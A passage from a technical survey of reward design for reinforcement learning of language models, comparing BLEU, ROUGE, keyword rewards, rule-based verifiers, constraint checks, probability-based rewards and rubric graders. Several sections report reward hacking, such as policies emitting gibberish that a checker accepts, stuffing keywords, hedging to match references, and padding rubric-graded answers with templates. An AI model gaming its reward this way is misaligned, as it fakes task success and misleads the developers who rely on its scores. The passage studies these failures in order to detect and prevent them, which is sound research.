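In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared a BLEU reward with their own method and several others, using 10,000 open-ended prompts and averaging three runs for each result. On Qwen2.5-3B, BLEU raised the average score over five benchmarks from 9.6 to 23.8, but SFT on the same prompts reached 26.7 and training with the reward model reached 28.8. On Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU raised the average from 11.6 to 31.6, but SFT reached 36.3 and the reward model 37.3.

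| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU | 10,000 drawn at random |
| References | People and various models, up to 512 tokens | GPT-4o-mini, probably about 650 tokens on average |
| Longest answer in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Main SFT comparison | One pass | Three passes, four times the learning rate |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, with rule checks on some benchmarks |

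Both studies used the same judge, so the choice of judge cannot explain the conflict. Both also used the Arena-Hard benchmark, in which the judge compares each answer with one by an older version of GPT-4. In the first study, the BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.3 on this benchmark and one-pass SFT scored 22.1, but in the second, the BLEU-trained model scored 44.1 and SFT scored 53.2.

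The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues trained their SFT models more thoroughly. In the first study, SFT also scores higher than BLEU on Arena-Hard after 1,250 steps of SFT, by 31.4 to 29.3. In both studies, then, a well-trained SFT model does better than BLEU on Qwen, and the main difference is how much better.

Random prompts probably widened the gap. In the first study, BLEU did 4.6 points worse with them than with hard prompts. Longer references may also have hurt BLEU. References that all come from one capable model should suit SFT, because they give it a single consistent style to learn. These explanations are inferences from the differences between the studies, because neither group varied the other's experimental conditions one at a time.

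### How much of the gain is due to BLEU

GRPO sometimes improves a model whatever the reward. Chang and colleagues tested random rewards because earlier research had found that they improved some Qwen models' mathematical reasoning. On general requests, random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by one point and lowered the smaller model's by 4.3. Jiang and colleagues also found that random rewards raised the two base models' averages by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random rewards cut the average from 40.9 to 12.7. The gains from BLEU therefore depend on information in the score.

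That information need not be about the quality of the content, though. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with several rewards. The model correctly answered 47.7% of test problems after training with random rewards, 63.7% with a reward for format alone, and 77.8% with GRPO on a curated set of problems. The format reward ignored whether answers were correct, yet its score was about halfway between the other two, although the random-reward and format-only results each came from a single run.

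An experiment by Jiang and colleagues provides a similar control for open-ended text. They trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model on 10,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its average on the open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 22.6, close to the 23.8 it reached when trained on open-ended prompts with a BLEU reward. Both rewards seem to have mostly taught the base model to address the request in an orderly way, which any sensible reward might do. BLEU itself may have improved the writing only slightly.

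### Rewarding keywords instead of word sequences

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), also scores overlap, but only on words that a language model has picked as important. GPT-4o-mini does this preparation before training starts:

1. It reads the question and lists the key points that an answer must cover.
2. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference answer. These make up about 15% of the reference.
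3. It writes three to six short Python functions that check the style of the reference, such as its length or use of lists, and gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1.

During training, a program searches the policy's answer $y$ and the reference $z$ for the keywords of each key point $m$. This produces two lists, $K_y^m$ and $K_z^m$, which keep the order of the keywords and any repeats. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

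$$r_c=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}\big(K_z^m,K_y^m\big)}{\max\big(|K_z^m|,\,|K_y^m|\big)}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. The style reward $r_s$ is the total weight of the style checks that the answer passes, and the final reward is the average of $r_c$ and $r_s$. With several references, the program takes the best match for each key point.

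In the earlier refund example, the reference is "The refund was issued today and will reach your card within five days." Suppose the first key point is the refund's status, with the keywords "refund", "issued" and "today", and the second is its arrival, with the keywords "card" and "five days". One style check, weighted 0.6, requires 9 to 17 words, and another, weighted 0.4, requires a single paragraph without a list.

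| Reply | Content | Style | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated copy (false) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.700 + 0.300 = 1.000 |
| Fragments | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.700 |
| Paraphrase (true) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Deflection | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.200 |

The negated copy earns the same 0.700 as the fragments, plus 0.300 for passing the length check, for a total of 1. With these keywords, the word "not" doesn't affect the score, whereas ROUGE-L deducted a little for it. The true paraphrase's GRPO advantage rises from −0.65 under ROUGE-L to −0.02 because it passes the style checks. If a second reference supplied the keywords "sent", "money back", "card" and "Friday", the paraphrase would score 1, the same as the false negated copy.

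In training, RLVRR achieved the best average scores in the comparison, 31.1 on Qwen2.5-3B and 39.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. It beat SFT on ten times as much data by 0.6 and 1.3 points (SFT scored 30.5 and 38.5), though the paper calls it substantially better. It beat BLEU by much more, 7.3 and 8.2 points. Part of that improvement doesn't depend on a model judge, since RLVRR also beat BLEU on IFEval, where code checks whether an answer obeys constraints such as a required format (37.7% against 29.2% for the smaller model).

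In further runs on the smaller model, removing the style checks lowered the average from 31.1 to 28.3, and removing the keywords lowered it to 18.1. Replacing the chosen keywords with random words from the reference, excluding very common ones, still gave an average of 27.0. Ignoring common words and checking style may therefore account for much of the advantage over BLEU, with the language model's choice of keywords adding about four points. Using one reference instead of three lowered the average by only 0.4 points.

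### Can a policy stuff its answers with keywords?

When Jiang and colleagues used a simpler version of the reward, which counted only the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the policy wrote excessively long answers to include more of them. Its average fell to 17.8, about the same as with no content reward. The style checks were still in place, so they evidently did not prevent the long answers.

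The full formula penalizes repetition, because repeated keywords lengthen the policy's list and increase the denominator. A reply that uses "refund" three times, followed by "issued" and "today", scores 3/5 on the first key point instead of 1.

However, words that are not keywords do not lower the content reward, so a policy can still hedge. The reply "Your refund may have been issued today or may still be pending, and could reach your card in two days, five days or ten days" gives the customer almost no information, but it contains every keyword in the right order and gets the full content reward. At 25 words it fails the length check, which leaves a reward of 0.700, still more than the 0.625 for the true paraphrase.

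In the reported runs, the policy did not visibly exploit this. Its answers grew longer at first, then shortened and settled, while the policy trained with a reward model kept writing longer ones. That is encouraging, but the runs made a single pass over 10,000 prompts, and Jiang and colleagues used model judges and rule checks without human ratings. Stronger optimisation could produce a different result.

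### A small scorer trained on quality ratings

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with PrefBERT, a small model of 150 million parameters that was trained on about 19,000 rated answers. PrefBERT takes a reference and an answer and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Like ROUGE, it uses neither the user's request nor outside facts.

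*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the same work by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition. A person gave a 58-word answer 4 out of 5 and a rambling 688-word answer 1 out of 5. PrefBERT scored them 0.82 and 0.45, and ROUGE-L scored them 0.08 and 0.06. BERTScore ranked the worse answer higher, with scores of 0.80 and 0.82.

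Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and a 3-billion-parameter reward model in turn as the reward. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four authors also rated answers to 150 sampled prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | GPT-4's mean rating | People's mean rating | People's ratings of 4 or 5 | Words per answer |
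|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13.4% | 146 |

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed most about the policy trained with the reward model. GPT-4 ranked it first, while people ranked it below the starting model because its answers were far too long. By step 60 of training, its answers were already reaching the 1,024-token limit. If GPT-4.1-mini is also biased toward longer answers, it may have overrated the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B in the study by Chang and colleagues, where that model averaged 686 tokens and the version trained with a reward model averaged 554.

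The judges also disagreed about ROUGE-L. GPT-4 rated the ROUGE-trained model below the starting model, while people rated it slightly above. The difference in the human ratings is well within chance, so the ratings give no good evidence of harm or benefit. The ROUGE-trained model repeated itself more: 8.6% of its word pairs occurred more than once, up from 4.7% before training. Its answers also tended to be generic. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, for example, it defined each one instead.

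PrefBERT did best in human evaluation among the trained models, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.60 and 3.50). That is impossible if the overall rating averages the same ratings. Four of the overall percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 82 but not out of 150, so some ratings may be missing.

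During training, the ROUGE-L score rose by only 0.05. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak. GRPO rescales differences in reward between responses, so small differences are not a problem in themselves, and it is more likely that they were mostly noise. Either way, because the score rose so little, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a policy learns to score highly on ROUGE.

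SFT did much worse than the ROUGE-L reward here, although both used the same references. Many of the references were Reddit answers, which were casual and sometimes wrong, and the SFT model learned to answer some questions with "I don't know". An overlap reward can only reinforce answers the policy already writes, which may protect a good policy from bad references. That could explain why SFT did better than the reward with GPT-4o-mini's references but not with these.

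### Results from models that already follow instructions

Arranged by starting model, the results form a clearer pattern. The scales differ between studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Starting model | Reward | Before | After | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Chang and colleagues) | BLEU | 34.3 | 44.6 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Jiang and colleagues) | BLEU | 11.6 | 31.6 | GPT-4.1-mini and rules |
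| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | BLEU | 29.1 | 32.2 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BLEU | 40.9 | 39.4 | GPT-4.1-mini and rules |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | ROUGE-L | 3.59 | 3.37 | GPT-4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | ROUGE-L | 3.21 | 3.31 | People |

Overlap rewards helped base models a lot, a model with some SFT a little, and instruct models hardly or not at all. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance on summaries from a better policy. Prompts, references and model families also vary between the rows, so the pattern is only suggestive.

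*Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained a model to write teaching explanations and had GPT-5-nano compare the results. The model trained with a ROUGE reward scored 40 Elo points above the baseline, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. But it scored only three points above a model that had continued ordinary pretraining, and 47 points below one whose reward came from a small model that compares meaning. Adding ROUGE to that reward lowered the score by 12 points.

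*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training on a metric gave the best result on that metric, usually at the expense of the others, much as Ranzato and colleagues had found with headlines ten years earlier. Training on BLEU gave the best average across the metrics. That average measures similarity to the reference answers, so it doesn't show whether a listener would have found the answers better.

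The IFEval drop on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the most useful warning for a developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model. BLEU training raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 34.3 to 39.6 but lowered its IFEval accuracy from 76.8% to 69.2%. Training with the reward model instead raised Arena-Hard to 50.7 and left IFEval almost unchanged at 76.0%. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have missed that BLEU training made the model worse at following explicit instructions.

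## Rule-based verifiers and answer matching beyond mathematics

IFEval scores answers with short Python functions that test for things like a word limit or a required phrase. These functions can also serve as a reward, but how useful that reward is depends on how much of the task they cover.

### What a program can check

Suppose that a company wants refund replies of 9 to 40 words, without lists, that mention certain words and state the amount in the form "Refund: 20.00". Four functions can test this:

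```python
import re

def length_ok(reply):
    return 9 <= len(reply.split()) <= 40

def no_list(reply):
    return not re.search(r"^\s*[-*]", reply, re.M)

def has_words(reply, words):
    return all(w in reply.lower() for w in words)

def amount_ok(reply, amount_due):
    found = re.search(r"Refund: (\d+\.\d\d)", reply)
    return found is not None and float(found.group(1)) == amount_due
```

The first function counts words, the second looks for a line that starts with a dash or an asterisk, and the third searches for the required words. RLVRR's style checks are like these three. The fourth extracts the amount and compares it with the payment record. It can catch an error that ROUGE misses, because `amount_due` comes from the payment system and not from an old reply.

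Each function tests only what its code states. `has_words` accepts "non-refundable" as a mention of "refund", and `amount_ok` rejects "We have sent you 20.00" because the label is missing. The reply "Refund: 20.00. We will not be sending this money back to you" passes all four checks if 20.00 is the right amount and "refund" is the only required word.

Developers combine checks by multiplying or adding their scores. *RESYN* multiplies a score for the required layout by a score for the answer, so a correct answer in the wrong layout gets nothing. Multiplying stops a policy from earning reward for layout alone, but it can leave little training signal. If a prompt has five constraints and each reply has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, only one reply in 32 on average meets them all. In about 60% of groups of 16 replies, every reply would then score zero, and those groups would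 give GRPO no training signal. Adding points for each constraint avoids this, but it lets a policy meet the easy constraints and neglect the hardest one.

### Correct answers that fail and bad answers that pass

A verifier makes a *false rejection* when it fails a correct answer because of its unexpected form, and a *false acceptance* when it passes an incorrect answer. Its recall is the share of correct answers that pass, and its precision is the share of passing answers that are correct.

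In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used programs that compare a model's final answer with a stored one. They sampled questions from four mathematics datasets and one general dataset that includes physics and finance. GPT-4o labelled the models' answers as correct or incorrect, and on 1,000 examples its labels agreed closely with those of two people (kappa 0.93). The table gives the programs' results on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

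| Checker | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, general dataset |
|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly compares strings) | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math (parses formulas) | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math (parses formulas) | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 in every case, so an answer that passed was almost certainly correct. But outside mathematics, the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Those questions had short reference answers, so free text would presumably be harder to check. According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of false rejections is natural language in the model's answer or the reference.

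Even in mathematics, rule-based verifiers can reject answers that look obviously right to a person. One program rejected "45°" because the stored answer was π/4. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule rejected the decimal 0.028672 when the expected answer was the equal fraction 448/15625.

A language model can recognise such equivalents, but it may also accept wrong answers. On 500 mathematics problems in the same paper, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, including one whose final answer boxes were empty. Huang and colleagues found far fewer false acceptances with similar language-model checkers, probably in part because the 32-billion-parameter model they were grading gave fewer wrong answers.

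### What each error does to training

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's answer is correct, $a$ the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, and $b$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If these errors are random, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p(1-a)+(1-p)b=b+(1-a-b)\,p$$

As long as $a+b<1$, a higher $p$ still brings a higher reward, so random errors only weaken the signal.

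In practice, a checker's errors depend on the form of the answer, and false rejections then have different effects from false acceptances. False rejections mostly waste correct answers or narrow their form. If a checker accepts only fractions, a policy that sometimes writes fractions will learn to always write them, which does little harm in mathematics. If the checker rejects every correct answer in a group, the group provides no training signal.

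The policy can learn to exploit false acceptances, because when a bad answer passes, training makes similar answers more likely. GRPO makes this worse on prompts the policy cannot solve, because the only passing answer in a group gets a large advantage whether or not it is correct.

Huang and colleagues observed both effects when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% when a small language model reviewed the answers that the rules had rejected. More training did not close the gap caused by the false rejections.

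The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. On existing answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell steeply, and accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. Even the best checkpoint before the collapse reached only 55.6% accuracy.

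The same thing happened on the general dataset. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, rose from 36.4% to 41.4% after training with rules alone. Adding a checker that other researchers had trained raised it to 45.0%, but adding the exploited checker instead lowered it to 35.9%, slightly below the accuracy before training. The gap between 41.4% and 45.0% is about seven questions and could be chance.

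A checker's accuracy on existing answers was therefore a poor guide to its value as a reward, as with BLEU. The checker's output format may matter more. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that a policy has more to manipulate when the checker writes out its reasoning, though the two checkers also differ in size and training data.

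### Training on constraints

These checkers all compare an answer with a known result, so a policy has to solve the problem to pass, unless it games the checker. Length and keyword checks don't test whether a response does the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when such checks are the whole reward.

The researchers took requests from *Tulu 3*'s fine-tuning data and appended constraints such as "the word interview should appear at least 5 times". They used IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones, each with its own checking function. The reward was the sum of the points for the constraints that an answer met. To test whether the skill carried over to new constraints, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that did not occur in training, such as writing two statements for every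 question.

They trained several models with GRPO, including the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from before its reinforcement learning stage. In another run on that model, they added a reward model to the checks.

| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
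| Constraint checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

The policy learned to follow constraints, including ones it had not been trained on. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which consists of everyday requests, fell by 12.2 points, or more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the effect on other benchmarks as slight, which fits the mathematics score but not the AlpacaEval 2 score.

They conclude that the trained models put the constraint ahead of the rest of the request. To test this directly, they had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts against the same prompts with the constraint removed. The model got higher ratings on both before training. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since an answer that obeys an odd constraint looks worse to a judge that isn't shown the constraint. The fall on AlpacaEval 2 is better evidence because its prompts had no added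 constraints.

In one extreme case, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages and five particular words. The policy repeated those five words in bold without attempting the problem. A program could have checked the answer (a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan), but the reward covered only the constraints.

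A Qwen2.5-7B base model trained this way scored 53.7% on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on school mathematics. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's lack of earlier instruction training. However, Huang and colleagues measured 88.2% on the same mathematics benchmark for the base model without constraint training, so that training or a difference in prompting must also have contributed.

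### Adding a reward model to the checks

For the last row of the table, Pyatkin and colleagues combined the total from the constraint checks, $V$, with a reward model's score for the whole answer, $S$:

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one constraint, worth one point, a good answer that meets it scores 2, keyword spam that meets it scores 0.5, and a good answer that misses it scores 0. The spam no longer gets the highest score, but it still scores higher than a good answer that misses the constraint.

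The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but gave up most of the gain on IFBench, where it scored 30, compared with 44.6 for the checks alone. Pyatkin and colleagues call the result slightly lower, which understates the drop on new constraints. The run with the reward model used 1,100 steps and eight answers per prompt, whereas their standard setting was 16 answers, and runs of 2,000 steps took about a day. Less training may account for some of the difference.

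### Separating the prompts from the reward

AlpacaEval 2 scores fell when the reward did not depend on whether the policy answered the request. A verifier that checks the final answer avoids this fault, so it might also improve open-ended replies. The usual comparison can't show whether it does, because developers train with verifiers on mathematics and with reward models on conversations. If the policy trained with a reward model converses better, the cause could be the reward or the practice in conversation.

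*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompt source and the type of reward separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO recipe on 5,000 prompts from one of three sources: competition mathematics, web questions (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests. A rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared the web answers with stored ones. Other runs used an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored responses without reference answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for length.

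| Prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 54.0 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
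| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

The two mathematics runs used the same problems in the same order, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the reward. Switching to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the mathematics runs and 12.7 points for the runs on web questions. The runs with the reward model differed only in their prompts, and their scores rose from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended. The reward model therefore helped most where answers could differ in more than their final result. More verifiable data did not make up for the lack of the reward model, since a model that other researchers had trained with the same web verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3.

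Both verifier runs still improved greatly on the base model, probably because a base model can do little with a request before training, as in Jiang and colleagues' run on mathematics problems. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, the verifier runs scored 23.0 and 23.3 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.8 before training. The run that used a reward model on chat prompts scored 35.1. Checking final answers gave the instruction-tuned model little help with open-ended requests, but it did not cause the damage that constraint checks did.

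The experiments by Yin and colleagues show that checking answers to other questions is a poor substitute for a reward model on chat requests. They do not quite establish the broader conclusion that open-ended gains require a reward model, because the chat prompts have no single correct answer to verify and no run scored them with a programmatic grader such as BLEU.

### What the model judges leave open

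The language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct assigned all of the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores. Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the policies again. On AlpacaEval 2, the two verifier-trained policies dropped to 8.9 and 11.4, and the chat policy trained with the reward model dropped from 61.2 to 21.9. The order stayed the same, but the chat policy's lead over the verifier-trained policies shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge.

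Length explains only part of the chat policy's lead. Its median AlpacaEval answer had 729 tokens, compared with 434 to 440 for the verifier runs. The chat policy still led the policy trained with the mathematics verifier by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

Such a correction can't remove preferences that the reward model and the judges may share, such as a preference for confident or agreeable answers. A policy trained to score well with the reward model would then also score well with the judges, whether or not people found its answers more useful. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed in this way about a policy trained with a reward model. Yin and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that the reward and the prompts change what judges prefer, but because no people rated the answers, it doesn't show how much of the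 change users would welcome.

### The policy's own probability as the reward

Another way to avoid both false rejections and a separate checker is to measure how likely the policy was to give the reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their version VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*.

The method splits a response to prompt $x$ into the reasoning $z$ and the final answer $y$. Suppose that exactly one string, the reference answer $y^*$, is correct. For a given piece of reasoning, a verifier that pays 1 for this string and 0 for everything else then has the expected reward

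$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The right-hand side is the policy's probability of the reference answer, which a program can compute directly. The policy generates only the reasoning, then the program appends the reference answer and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each answer token. No checker is needed because the policy doesn't sample an answer. The estimate of the training gradient is also less noisy because it no longer depends on which answer the policy sampled.

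The update makes reasoning more likely when it gives the reference answer a high probability. It also trains the policy to reproduce that answer, as SFT does, but weights this step by the same probability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with seven apples when the answer is six. Plain SFT would train the policy to write "6" after an argument for 7, but here the weight is very small, so the step has little effect.

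On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 33.3% to 46.9%, while training with a model-based verifier raised it to 47.0%. VeriFree's equivalence to training with a verifier is exact only if a single string counts as correct. If the reference is 8/5, a policy that reliably reaches the right answer but usually writes it as 1.6 gets a low reward, so the problem of false rejection remains in a milder form.

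*RLPR* (2025) uses a similar reward but averages the probabilities of the tokens, while VeriFree multiplies them. For a reference answer of $T$ tokens,

$$r_{\text{VeriFree}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}),\qquad r_{\text{RLPR}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$$

### Why long answers are harder

As Jiang and colleagues point out, both methods' own experiments used answers of about ten words. The formulas suggest why longer ones are difficult.

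Suppose each word is one token in the 13-word refund reference, "The refund was issued today and will reach your card within five days". In one attempt, the policy correctly reasons that the refund went out, then gives every word of the reference a probability of 0.9. In a second attempt, it wrongly reasons that the refund failed, which lowers the probability of "issued" to 0.02 and leaves the rest unchanged.

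| Reasoning | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.254 | 0.900 |
| Wrong | 0.006 | 0.832 |

The product of the word probabilities clearly separates the two. But for a 300-word reference with the same probabilities, the product for the correct reasoning would be about $2\times10^{-14}$. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but, unlike GRPO, does not rescale the result, so almost no training signal would remain. The average probability stays at 0.9 for any length, but like ROUGE it weights every word equally, so the one word among 300 that decides whether the reply is true changes it by only 0.003.

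These rewards have one advantage over ROUGE. The same policy scores all of its attempts, so its preference for different wording lowers the rewards for good and bad reasoning alike, and comparing the attempts removes some of that effect. But VeriFree also needs a boundary between reasoning and answer. In customer support the whole reply is the answer, so the reward would score only the reasoning before it and never a reply the policy had written itself.

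Jiang and colleagues tested RLPR on their 10,000 open-ended prompts. It averaged 27.5 on Qwen2.5-3B and 36.7 on Qwen2.5-7B, well above BLEU but less than a point above SFT on the same references.

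## Audits of models trained on rubrics and model graders

For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and during training a model grader marks each criterion as met or unmet. This removes the need for a stored answer, which overlap scores and rewards based on the policy's own probabilities both require. Paraphrases no longer lose points, but the policy can exploit the grader's mistakes and anything the rubric leaves out.

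### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues helped to establish this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The usual reward is a weighted sum. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as true and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns that criterion's points by avoiding the fault.

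Suppose a customer asks what has happened to a refund and the policy replies: "We are sorry for the trouble. Refunds take up to five days to arrive. If yours is late, please contact your bank. We are always happy to help." A constructed rubric with six criteria could score it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whether the company has issued the refund | 6 | No | 0 |
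| Gives the time a refund takes to arrive | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains what to do if the money is late | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Apologises | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Offers further help | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Blames the customer | −2 | No | 2 |

The reward is 14/20, or 0.70, although the reply doesn't answer the question. The reference reply from the earlier example, "The refund was issued today and will reach your card within five days", answers it but earns only 13/20, or 0.65. The grader applied the criteria correctly. It would also give the reference reply 0.65 if the refund had failed, because no criterion refers to the payment record.

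### Scoring checkpoints with a second grader

A developer can check whether a policy is exploiting its grader by saving copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and scoring their answers with a grader that wasn't used in training. Gao and colleagues did this with their gold reward model, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did it for rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same answers to test prompts from other datasets. Claude costs 20 times as much per token, which is why developers use the cheaper model as the grader in training.

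On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health prompts with criteria written by physicians, scores from both Claude and GPT-4o-mini rose at first. Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. For a model trained on science rubrics and tested on research questions, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen about 22 points by step 600. By then the model had learned to write templates with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

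A grader that is simply too generous or too strict cannot produce this pattern. Let $q(t)$ be the policy's average quality at step $t$, and suppose that each grader's average score is a scaled and shifted version of it:

$$S_{\text{training}}(t)=a\,q(t)+b,\qquad S_{\text{second}}(t)=a'q(t)+b',\qquad a,a'>0$$

The constants $b$ and $b'$ are fixed biases that move a whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so both scores must rise and fall with quality. If $a$ and $a'$ differ, the gap between the curves can widen, so a widening gap is weaker evidence than curves that move in opposite directions.

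However, a grader's fixed penalty for some feature is not a constant of this kind, because its average effect depends on how often the feature appears. Suppose the second grader takes 10 points off any answer with a bulleted list. If the policy goes from using lists in 10% of its answers to 90%, the average deduction grows from 1 point to 9. The curves can then diverge because the second grader is wrong about lists. Opposite movements therefore show that the policy has learned something the two graders score differently, but not which grader is right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a second grader whose errors change with the policy. They point to the templates as further evidence that the training grader was at fault.

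### Criteria credited by mistake

A policy can score well because the grader credits criteria that its answers do not meet, or because its answers meet criteria that do not add up to a good answer. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each field they used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training.

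Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. To see what happened during training, the researchers looked at criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

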